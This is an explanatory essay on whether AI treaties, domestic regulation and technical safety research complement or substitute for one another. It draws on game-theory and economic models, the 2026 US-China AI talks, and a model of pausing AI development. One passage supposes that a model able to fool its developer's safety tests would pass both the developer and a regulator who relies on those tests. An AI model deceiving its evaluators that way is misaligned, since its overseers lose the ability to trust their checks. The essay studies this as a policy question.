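# AI treaties, regulation and technical safety research: complements or substitutes?

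## What are the three instruments, and what is the dispute about?

Companies in the United States, China and a few other countries are building AI systems that can write software, carry out long tasks without supervision and help with scientific research. The dangers people see in these systems range from fraud and cyberattacks to the loss of human control over machines more capable than their makers. Most proposals for dealing with these dangers involve treaties between states, regulation within a state, or technical research on making the systems safe. The dispute is about whether these three instruments are complements or substitutes. Some people think work on one makes the others more useful, while others think the three compete for attention, money and political will, or that success with one weakens the case for another.

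### Treaties

A treaty, in the broad sense, is any binding agreement between states. Unlike a national law or a research result, it can give a government grounds to expect restraint from its rival. American constitutional law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that need the Senate's consent. A president can conclude other kinds alone, and a successor can usually drop them more easily.

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, uses a simple model to show why that expectation matters. In the model, two countries could each build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise you get a world order you like. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise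 the rival gets the world order it wants. A government that expects its rival to rush should therefore rush too, because building first lowers the risk of extinction and gives it the world order it prefers if humanity survives.

Suppose that the eventual risk falls to 10% if neither country rushes. A government that expects restraint from its rival would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing, and the better prize may well not be worth that. So it is stable for both countries to rush and also stable for both to hold back, and which outcome occurs depends on what each believes about the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, and an agreement needs penalties heavy enough to change that. In a stag hunt, the agreement mostly has to reassure each side that the other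 will hold back. Carlsmith chose the percentages for illustration, and he adds that a government that does not believe in the risk may rush regardless and may not want a deal at all.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the precedents he mentions, is a working treaty that bans a whole class of weapons and sends international inspectors to check compliance. AI treaties exist only as drafts. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, presented one in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* MIRI's proposal would cover computing clusters as small as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a large AI data centre holds.

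### Domestic regulation

Domestic regulation means binding rules that one state, part of a state, or the European Union imposes on developers under its jurisdiction. Its distinctive strength is that a state can use courts, fines and inspectors with a right of entry to make companies do things they would rather not do. It is also well suited to harms such as fraud and discrimination, because countries have their own laws on these and little reason to harmonise them.

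The EU's AI Act is the best-known example of AI regulation. Among other things, it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

Carlsmith would go much further. He points out that one of the standard jobs of a state is to solve coordination problems that private actors will not solve by themselves, such as companies racing each other towards dangerous systems. He would require each company to produce a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Developers could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified that they met clear standards. The weakness of national regulation is that a developer in another country can carry on, and knowing that it will makes legislators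 at home less willing to act.

### Technical safety research

Technical safety research covers three kinds of work: making AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment research), measuring whether they do, and checking what developers are doing. Legislators and diplomats can demand a safe system, but they cannot tell engineers how to build or recognise one.

War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal of strategy and defence, describes one example of research that measures model behaviour. Researchers had large language models advise in simulated international crises and found that some, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more inclined than others to recommend nuclear options. That is worth knowing before a military staff uses such a model, but someone with authority still has to prevent its use.

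### Where each stood in December 2026

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit what developers may build. The EU and some US states, including California, have binding rules. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as having passed laws on AI in the past three years, though such laws do not necessarily constrain frontier developers much. Technical research continues in companies, universities and government institutes, but nobody has a reliable method for showing that a system much more capable than people would be safe.

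The United States and China have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which fall short of a treaty. Their officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this decision significant after more than two years without official talks.

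The first round of the AI dialogue took place in the United States in September, during regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi visited the White House days later. The two governments agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, regardless of how capable the systems are. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

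Neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification, and neither limits what the two countries build. War on the Rocks therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to become more transparent to each other, so that an accident does not turn into a war. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures have been useful, but they are easy to leave. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

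Expectations for the November talks were higher. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the talks, the two sides might settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report and how fast, and what happens if one of them fails to report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, was vaguer. In a speech on 10 November, reported in Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

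The leaders' meeting on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, produced little of this in public. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged more communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI, and human control over it at all times. Bessent went further, telling CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If he reported it correctly, the understanding of 2024 now extends from nuclear weapons to military decisions generally. But the US-funded broadcaster VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains it. It also concerns the use of AI by armed forces, so it places no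 new limits on developers.

The officials' own round was scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, and neither government is known to have announced a result. A few days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the substance of domestic regulation into an international negotiation. Binding limits look remote for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

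### Who holds what

Those who see the three instruments as complements give each a different job. Research supplies measurements, definitions and tools. Regulation forces developers to use them. Treaties remove the incentive to defect, so that a country with strict rules does not lose out to one with lax rules. They attribute much of the dispute to people having different risks in mind. A treaty is a clumsy way to deal with fraud, and a national law cannot end a race between great powers, so neither is better in general. They claim only that good versions of each instrument can help good versions of the others, which is compatible with thinking that much safety research does nothing to reduce risk and that most regulation and most conceivable treaties would be useless.

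David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that stopping AI is easier than regulating it. When critics read this as a case for dropping regulation and working for a global halt, he replied that he did not mean to set the two against each other, and that the stop he imagines is itself a particular form of regulation. He thinks that while countries are racing, none of them can accept rules that would significantly slow its developers, and that a stop would free each country to regulate according to its own values. People who would begin with state or national rules and build outwards disagree with him about the order of steps, but both camps want a global stop as well as regulation.

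Carlsmith instead divides the subject by what a society needs to be able to do, and names three factors. Safety progress is the ability to make more capable systems safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous a given step in development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to slow, limit or halt development when safety requires it. Technical research serves the first two. Restraint can come from a treaty or from domestic regulation. A single company can also exercise restraint by using its lead over competitors to do safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts.

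He wants serious effort on all three. He writes that if people who rule out restraint admit that humanity needs it to survive in some realistic scenarios, then their plan for those scenarios is to die. He is less enthusiastic about particular schemes. He is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, and he finds the international case much harder, partly because many versions of it would concentrate power over AI in few hands or cede ground to authoritarian governments.

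Carlsmith also rejects the advice that people concerned with AI safety should largely give up technical work and focus almost entirely on restraint. (MIRI, which began as a research institute, has moved a long way towards campaigning for a halt.) He argues that safety research is worth the effort even if alignment turns out to be difficult, especially research on building AI systems that can safely do alignment research. The usual reason for restraint, after all, is to give such research more time.

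Another group doubts that binding limits are possible or does not want them. John McGinnis, an American law professor, made an early case for research as a replacement for regulation. He argued in 2010 that rules on advanced AI would have to be global to work and that nations might instead fall into an arms race, so governments should fund research on safe systems rather than try to regulate. *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the debate, presents his view alongside a 2012 proposal by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox that review boards should vet AI research as they already vet medical studies.

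The present US administration objects to limits on other grounds. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology because he sees enormous potential in it and wants to keep the American lead. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. His government is willing to talk to Beijing and has sponsored a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Opinion in Washington is divided, though. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence outright.

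Advocates of binding rules reply that their opponents mistake a lack of will for an impossibility. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that negotiators need a shared risk, a shared goal and some means of verification and enforcement, but can work out the exact rules during the negotiation. This answers the objection that nobody can say what a treaty would contain, though it does not help much with a government that rejects the goal.

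### Three ways to compete

The claim that these instruments compete can mean quite different things. It may be about their effects. Two measures are substitutes in effect if more of one reduces the benefit of adding more of the other, and complements in effect if it increases that benefit. For example, a cheap and reliable way to make any AI system safe would greatly reduce the benefit of a treaty that halts development, while a better way to detect hidden data centres would increase it.

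The instruments may also compete for resources. An engineer who spends a year building inspection equipment for a treaty can't spend that year on alignment research, even if the two would work well together once finished. Similarly, teachers and textbooks are complements, but a school with a fixed budget still has to choose how much to spend on each.

Finally, the instruments may compete for support, because adopting or merely promising one can reduce public or political demand for another. A legislator who hears that companies have signed an accord, or that scientists are making good progress on alignment, may conclude that the problem is being handled and vote against a binding law. This can happen even if the accord achieves nothing and the scientists would have welcomed the law.

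## What would make them complements or substitutes?

How much good a measure does often depends on what else is in place. To find out whether two measures are complements or substitutes in effect, economists ask whether having more of one changes how much a little more of the other would help. If it doesn't, the effects add up, and people can judge each measure separately.

Let a be the level of technical safety research, g the level of governance (treaties and domestic regulation together), and S(a, g) the chance of a good outcome. The benefit of a little more research is the slope of S as a rises. The cross-partial derivative, ∂²S/∂a∂g, measures how that slope changes as g rises. Research and governance are complements in effect if this derivative is positive and substitutes in effect if it is negative.

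If the combined benefit of governance and research is a smooth function of both, more governance changes the value of additional research by the same amount as more research changes the value of additional governance. So someone who says a treaty would make alignment research more useful can't also say that alignment research makes the treaty less useful, unless they have switched from talking about effects to talking about political support.

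The test does not show whether either measure is worth having. A hotel benefits from having both smoke alarms and sprinklers, even though each saves fewer lives when the other is already installed. Nobody can measure a, g or S for advanced AI, so the values below are only illustrations. Whether the measures are complements or substitutes depends on the shape of S, and three simple shapes give quite different answers.

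### If either safeguard is enough

Imagine that research and governance are independent safeguards and that either could prevent a disaster alone. Let a be the chance that researchers find a way to make powerful systems safe, and g the chance that governments stop anyone from building dangerous ones. A disaster then happens only if both fail, so:

S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − g)

Suppose better research raises a from 0.5 to 0.6. If g is 0.5, the chance of a good outcome rises from 75% to 80%, a gain of 5 percentage points. If g is 0.8, it rises from 90% to 92%, a gain of only 2 points. The gain is smaller because research matters only when governance fails, and better governance fails less often. The cross-partial derivative is −1 for all values of a and g, so backups are always substitutes.

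This depends on the safeguards failing independently, which is a strong assumption. People who work on AI safety increasingly accept that no single technique can guarantee it, so they rely on several overlapping protections, an approach known as defence in depth. If every technique failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far failures overlap across seven alignment techniques and seven ways in which techniques can fail.

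The same problem could arise between research and governance. If a regulator licenses models on the strength of the developer's own tests, a model that can fool the tests gets past both the developer and the regulator. In the extreme case, the two safeguards always fail together. If a and g are both 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is then 50% instead of 75%. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 10 points if g is 0.5, but nothing if g is 0.8, because governance already covers everything that research would catch. Overlapping failures therefore make research and governance closer substitutes than the simple formula suggests.

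Whether research and governance look like substitutes also depends on how people measure the gains. In the example with independent safeguards, the better research removes a fifth of the remaining risk in both situations, from 25% to 20% and from 10% to 8%. Measured as a proportion, the benefit of research doesn't depend on governance, so the two no longer seem to be substitutes. Proportions are convenient for modelling, and Li Gan uses them in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where safety knowledge reduces every later hazard by the same factor. But percentage points are a better guide to how much a measure is worth, because they reflect how many disasters it can be expected to prevent. The research is therefore worth more in the first situation, where it lowers the risk by five points, than in the second, where it lowers it by two.

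### If neither works without the other

Some measures are useless separately. A test for dangerous capabilities does nothing if nobody runs it, and a law that requires systems to be safe does little if nobody can tell which ones are. If a good outcome requires both research and governance to succeed, and their chances of success are independent, then:

S = ag

The same improvement in research, from 0.5 to 0.6, now adds 5 percentage points when g is 0.5 (from 25% to 30%) and 8 when g is 0.8 (from 40% to 48%). The cross-partial derivative is +1, so the two are complements at every level.

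*Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI governance, comes fairly close to this view. It argues that governments lack the tools and technical staff to turn their aims into concrete policies and enforce them, which may limit their ability to reduce risk. It proposes targeted research on data, computing power, models and deployment, and more technical expertise inside government. This is a good reason to think that some research makes governance more valuable, but it doesn't support the formula's implication that research is worthless without governance. Companies have commercial reasons to adopt some safety techniques even if no law requires them, since customers don't like products that misbehave.

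*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research without regulation could do harm. ("P doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Without regulation, the post says, companies can choose whether to apply the results of safety research. Cautious companies will apply them and slow down, while reckless ones carry on and pull ahead. More capable companies also develop their systems faster, so the reckless ones extend their lead. If this is right, safety research is harmful when governance is weak and beneficial when it is strong, which would make research and governance very strong complements.

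The argument rests on the assumption that safety measures slow a company down. Many do, but a technique that makes a safe system as quick and cheap to build as an unsafe one would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. So the worry applies to safety research that produces expensive methods, and much less to research that makes existing methods cheaper.

### If research and governance add up to a threshold

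The alignment tax is the extra money, delay or lost performance involved in building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. markovial and Dakara expect it to fall somewhere between two extremes. If there is no tax, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system.

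*Alignment tax*, an EA Forum entry, describes two main ways of dealing with the tax, a distinction it traces to a talk that alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2020. One is to get people to accept the tax, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the existing algorithms that are easiest to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. Reducing the tax is mostly a job for research. Governance can make people more willing to accept it, because a fine makes the unsafe option less attractive and a treaty reassures each country that others are accepting the tax too.

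Success then depends on whether willingness to pay exceeds the tax. Suppose that each unit of research lowers the tax by as much as a unit of governance raises willingness to pay. Only the sum a + g then matters, and we can set it to zero at the point where success is as likely as not. Nobody knows exactly how large the tax will be or how much people will pay, so the chance of success doesn't jump from 0% to 100% at that point. It rises along an S-shaped curve. If the tax is far more than anyone will pay, a small step leaves it far too high. If people are already willing to pay much more than the tax, a further step is unnecessary. A step is most valuable in the middle, where it is most likely to tip the balance. The logistic curve is a standard choice for this:

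S = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + g))

At −3, the chance of success is about 5%. Adding one unit of either research or governance raises it to 12%, a gain of 7 points. The next unit raises it to 27%, a gain of 15. A unit of research therefore roughly doubles the benefit of the unit of governance that follows it. If the starting point is +1, where the chance of success is 73%, the first unit adds 15 points and the next adds only 7.

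The cross-partial derivative here is S(1 − S)(1 − 2S), which is positive when S is below 50% and negative when it is above. So research and governance are complements while success is unlikely and substitutes once it is likely. The turning point is at 50% only because this curve is symmetrical.

Different expectations about how hard alignment is may explain a good part of the dispute. Two people can agree about what research and governance do and still disagree about whether they are complements. In this model, if alignment is very hard, a breakthrough would give a treaty a real chance of working, but if alignment is nearly solved, the same breakthrough would make a treaty hardly worth the trouble.

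Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on a wiki about AI alignment, gives some idea of where the threshold might lie. It argues that any solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. These claims fit together well enough on an S-shaped curve. The essay measures the tax as the gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, and argues that society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but probably couldn't handle a tenfold one. With a tenfold productivity advantage, unsafe systems could multiply their share of the world's influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even a little cheating would soon matter a great deal.

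Raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of the efficiency of unsafe ones would therefore be worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%. The last step to 100% isn't that important either, because coordination can probably cover a small gap. These are one person's guesses, and the author thinks an exception is possible but unlikely. If a single project could outrun everyone else within days or weeks, it could stay ahead even with a very inefficient safe system, so the early gains in efficiency would matter most.

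The essay also suggests that the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems determines what governance is needed. If unsafe systems are only modestly more efficient, it might be enough for the most efficient jurisdictions to adopt rules that slightly hinder unsafe projects. If unsafe systems are many times more efficient, only strong international coordination could block them, which the author would be surprised to see. Research that narrows the gap could therefore replace a treaty and make domestic regulation much more likely to succeed.

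For this reason it can be misleading to treat governance as a single quantity. Let r be the chance that domestic regulation works and t the chance that a treaty works. If safe AI requires good research, and either regulation or a treaty would be enough to get developers to use that research, then S = a[1 − (1 − r)(1 − t)]. Research then complements both regulation and treaties, which are substitutes for each other. But if a treaty has no force until national laws put it into practice, and national laws fail without a treaty to restrain rivals, then S = art and every pair is complementary. No single answer covers all three instruments, so it makes sense to look at each pair.

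### How to divide a budget

Suppose there is a fixed amount of effort to divide between a and g, and each unit of effort raises either one by the same amount, so that a + g = 0.8. The chance of a good outcome depends on the division as follows.

| Research (a) | Governance (g) | Either is enough | Neither works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

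If either safeguard is enough, concentrating on one is best, because one strong safeguard is better than two mediocre ones. If neither works alone, balancing them is best. In the threshold model only the total matters, so every division is equally good, even when success is unlikely and the two are complements. Showing that two safeguards are complements therefore isn't enough to show that we should fund both, though people often infer this.

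Being unsure which formula is right does not settle the matter either. Someone who thinks it equally likely that either safeguard is enough alone and that both are needed would expect a 40% chance of success from every row in the table. *AI governance* (Dafoe, 2020) calls for a broad and diverse portfolio of research and policy work. These numbers justify a portfolio only for someone who thinks it more likely than not that both safeguards are needed. Anyone else would have to justify it on other grounds.

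Diminishing returns can make it better to split the budget. The best projects usually get money first, so the first half of a budget achieves more than the second. Suppose that spending the whole budget on one field still achieves 0.8, but that half the budget achieves 0.6 instead of 0.4. If either safeguard is enough, an even split now gives 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84, compared with 0.80 from funding only one field. Splitting is better as long as half the budget achieves more than about 0.55. The measures are still substitutes in effect, but it is worth paying for both. If neither works alone, the case for balance gets stronger, because an even split now gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Splitting is also better in the threshold model, because the two halves together achieve more than the whole budget would in one field.

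Diminishing returns may well matter more than the shape of S. *When causes multiply*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the rule that when measures' effects multiply, funders should divide their money in proportion to each measure's output elasticity. This is the percentage by which the outcome improves when spending on that measure rises by 1%. If 1% more spending on research improved the outcome by 1%, and 1% more on governance improved it by 0.1%, research should get ten times as much money as governance. If the effects add instead, funders should back whichever measure does the most good per dollar.

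A commenter on the post objected that few funders are large enough for multiplication to matter much. Cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement, but it might make saving lives from malaria only a fraction of a percent more valuable. The commenter thought diminishing returns within each field were likely to matter much more. The post's author largely agreed, and had already pointed out that a small group of donors can hardly change how the world divides its spending. Their best choice may be to put everything into whichever measure is scarcest. For example, if neither works alone and the world has a = 0.8 and g = 0.1, an extra 0.01 adds 0.8 points if it goes to governance and 0.1 points if it goes to research. So the two can be complements for the world as a whole even if each person or foundation specialises, though a government with a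 large budget for both is in a different position.

### Complements that compete

Even if research and governance make each other more effective, they need some of the same specialists and donors. In *Supermodularity*, lecture slides for an MIT game theory course, Yildiz treats such constraints as a separate aspect of complementarity, which requires that doing one activity enable the other, or at least not prevent it.

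Complementarity can make the competition for resources sharper. Suppose that neither research nor governance works alone, and that the chance of success is the effort on one multiplied by the effort on the other. If research has 0.7 units of effort and governance has 0.1, the chance is 7%. Moving 0.3 units from research to governance raises it to 16%, but research loses more than two fifths of its resources. The people who lose funding won't feel that governance is helping them, even though each remaining unit of research now adds four times as much to the chance of success.

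Crowding out of support is a separate problem because it changes the amount of the other measure rather than its usefulness. Suppose again that neither works alone, and that a and g are both 0.5, so the chance of success is 25%. A breakthrough that raises a to 0.6 would raise the chance to 30% if g stayed the same. But if legislators relax in response and g falls to 0.4, the chance falls to 24%. A fall of one sixth in g would be enough to cancel the gain.

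If either safeguard is enough, the same changes in a and g would raise the chance of success from 75% to 76%. In these examples, people who think research and governance depend on each other have more reason to worry about complacency than people who see them as backups. How often one measure actually reduces support for another is an empirical question that can't be settled with these formulas.

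### The precedent of liability and safety regulation

Economists have had a similar argument about liability, which makes a firm pay for harm after an accident, and safety regulation, which tells the firm what precautions to take beforehand. According to *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990), economists had generally seen the two as substitutes. The usual advice was to choose whichever was cheaper to administer, but governments used both. In their 1987 working paper, Kolstad and colleagues point out that American drug companies had to test their products before the Food and Drug Administration would license them, and still faced lawsuits if the drugs injured people.

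Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, showed why it could make sense to use both liability and regulation. In his model, each firm knows how much harm an accident at its own site would cause, but the regulator knows only the range across all firms. A regulator working alone therefore has to set one standard for every firm, which makes low-risk firms spend too much on precautions and lets high-risk firms spend too little. Liability lets each firm adjust to its own risk, but firms take too little care if their victims might not sue or if the damage could exceed what they own. Which instrument is better by itself depends on how serious these weaknesses are. Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), also considers administrative costs.

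In a numerical example in the working paper version of the model, Shavell supposes that an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the firm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on precautions. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit after an accident, the best policy combines liability with a lower standard of $70. Most firms then spend more than the standard requires because they fear being sued, and the standard affects only those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance, the best standard returns to $86.12, and adding liability to regulation achieves nothing because it is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard.

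Liability and regulation are complements in the everyday sense, since society usually does best with both, but they are substitutes by the cross-partial test. An inequality in the appendix of Shavell shows that tightening the standard never does more good with liability in place than without it, and often does less. This is because liability already leads many firms to take more care than the standard requires, so tightening it achieves less. The best standard is lower when liability is present for the same reason. Shavell's model therefore supports the claim that "we need both", but not the claim that "each makes the other more valuable". Much of the confusion over AI policy could come from treating these two claims as the same.

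Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar recommendation for a different reason. They assumed that victims always sue and firms can always pay, which removes Shavell's two problems with liability. In their model, a firm is liable only if a court decides after an accident that it took too little care, and the firm doesn't know beforehand how much care the court will expect. This uncertainty has two opposing effects. The firm may take too little care and still escape liability, which tempts it to save money. But a bit more care also reduces its chance of having to pay damages, which tempts it to overspend. If the firm has little idea what the court will expect, it takes too little care, because a bit more would hardly change its chance of being held liable. If it has a fairly precise idea, it takes too much, because a bit more greatly reduces that chance.

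In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, regulation always makes the firm take more care. It therefore helps when liability alone would produce too little care and does harm when liability alone would produce too much. Using both is best if the firm is very uncertain about the court's standard, if it expects the court to be much too lenient, or if extra precautions are expensive. Even then, the regulator should require less than the ideal amount of care, because liability will push the firm beyond the minimum. Kolstad and colleagues saw great uncertainty in genetic engineering, then a new technology with little scientific evidence about possible accidents, and little uncertainty in car accidents, where the law was well settled.

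Later work refined these results but did not return to a simple choice between liability and regulation. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument about uncertainty needed one more mild assumption to be complete. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds another reason to use both. Negligence liability alone is inefficient when money can't fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury, and potential victims can also affect their own exposure to the risk.

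The answer changed because economists began to model how each instrument fails. If liability worked perfectly, regulation would add nothing. In their models, regulation helps because firms can go bankrupt, escape a lawsuit or misjudge how a court will rule, and liability helps because regulators lack information. Courts have little experience of what precautions to expect from developers of advanced AI, and Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson recommend using both instruments in that situation. But an AI catastrophe could cause far more damage than any company could pay for. That is closer to Shavell's case of firms with too few assets, where regulation is needed and liability adds nothing.

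## Does slowing AI development help safety research or hold it back?

The argument for slowing down is that safety research takes time. If companies build each generation of AI before researchers have learned to control the last one, a safety method that needs two more years of work will come too late. Slower development would give researchers those two years. Restraint and research would then be complements, since a delay is more valuable if researchers use it well, and research is more valuable if it finishes in time.

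For a slowdown to work, researchers have to make real progress on safety during the delay, and what they learn has to apply to the more powerful systems that come later. Systems already in use must be acceptably safe in the meantime, and less careful rivals must not catch up. Researchers also need suitable systems to study, which some critics think a pause would take away.

### What an extra month buys

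Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that covers most of these conditions. He explains it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and applies it to companies racing each other in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and to agreements between countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the basic version, a single developer can develop AI faster or slower.

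The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can do all the work of a software engineer and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The catastrophe he considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. Capability rises at this rate:

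dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the developer's total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research. Because of the square root, quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace. But K doubles every six months, and φ(F) increases tenfold over the period because better models are better at AI research, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. At full speed, the developer uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, and the whole period takes 18 months. The second half of the rise in capability takes only the last three months.

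Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The safety yield is the amount that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5%, and Gan sets it at 0.086. Knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger from a model of a given capability, which builds up each month the model is in use. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Its total depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Knowledge from research reduces both. A month of research removes 8.3% of the danger at every later stage, and a year removes about 64%.

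The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed H is about 1.39, so the chance is about 75%.

Now suppose that the developer stops making its models more capable for a month, continues its safety research, and then carries on from where it left off at the same pace as before. The pause removes a fraction of all the hazard still to come, but it adds a month of exposure to the current model. The value of a month is the difference:

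value of a month = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of waiting

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.12. The value falls over time because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead. By month 16, pausing makes a catastrophe more likely.

If computing power also stops growing, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the yield to produce this drop, so it is not a finding. He took both percentages and the 18 months from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where they are the judgements of a group of forecasters. The forecasters gave the 40% for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a year's pause.

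He assumed most of the other inputs, including the growth of computing power and an even split between the two kinds of danger. He also notes that AI researchers surveyed give much lower risks, with medians of 5% to 10%, and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The model's numbers illustrate the argument but do not estimate what a real pause would do.

### If the research achieves nothing

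If the yield is zero, a pause produces no knowledge and only adds the hazard of waiting. Slowing down then does harm, because the developer takes the same risky steps but spends longer with each dangerous model. For example, cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7% stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the developer do its research with models that are 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule slows progress most near the end, when each month is most dangerous.

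An early pause can still help, because computing power keeps growing while the developer waits, and the developer then gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A year's pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during it. If the pause begins after about month 13, the extra exposure outweighs this benefit. The result also depends on the assumption that doubling the pace of development only doubles the monthly danger of moving to stronger models. If rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, as many critics of pauses believe, catching up after a pause could make things worse.

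The model assumes that the developer will eventually reach the end of the takeoff period. It compares only fast and slow ways of getting there, so it isn't an argument against stopping permanently. Someone who thinks safety research is hopeless has little reason to want slightly slower development, but may have an excellent reason to want a permanent halt, which would avoid the most dangerous AI models.

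### As the research gets better

As the yield of safety research rises from zero, the value of an extra month first rises and then falls. Better research removes a larger share of the remaining danger each month, but it also leaves less for an extra month to remove. Suppose researchers have a year before a dangerous model arrives, and each month of work removes 4% of the remaining danger. After a year, 61% of the original danger is left, and a 13th month would remove 2.5% of the original amount. If each month removes 8%, 37% is left after a year, and the 13th month would remove 2.9%. If each month removes 16%, 12% is left, and the 13th month would remove 2.0%.

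Gan reports results from his model in which only the yield changes and the underlying danger stays the same. The difference between the two risks, shown in the last column, rises and falls in a similar way for a year-long pause.

| Later danger removed by a month of research | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 86% | 60% | 26 |
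| 8.3% | 75% | 40% | 35 |
| 10.2% | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 12.1% | 51% | 15% | 36 |
| 15.8% | 32% | 6% | 26 |

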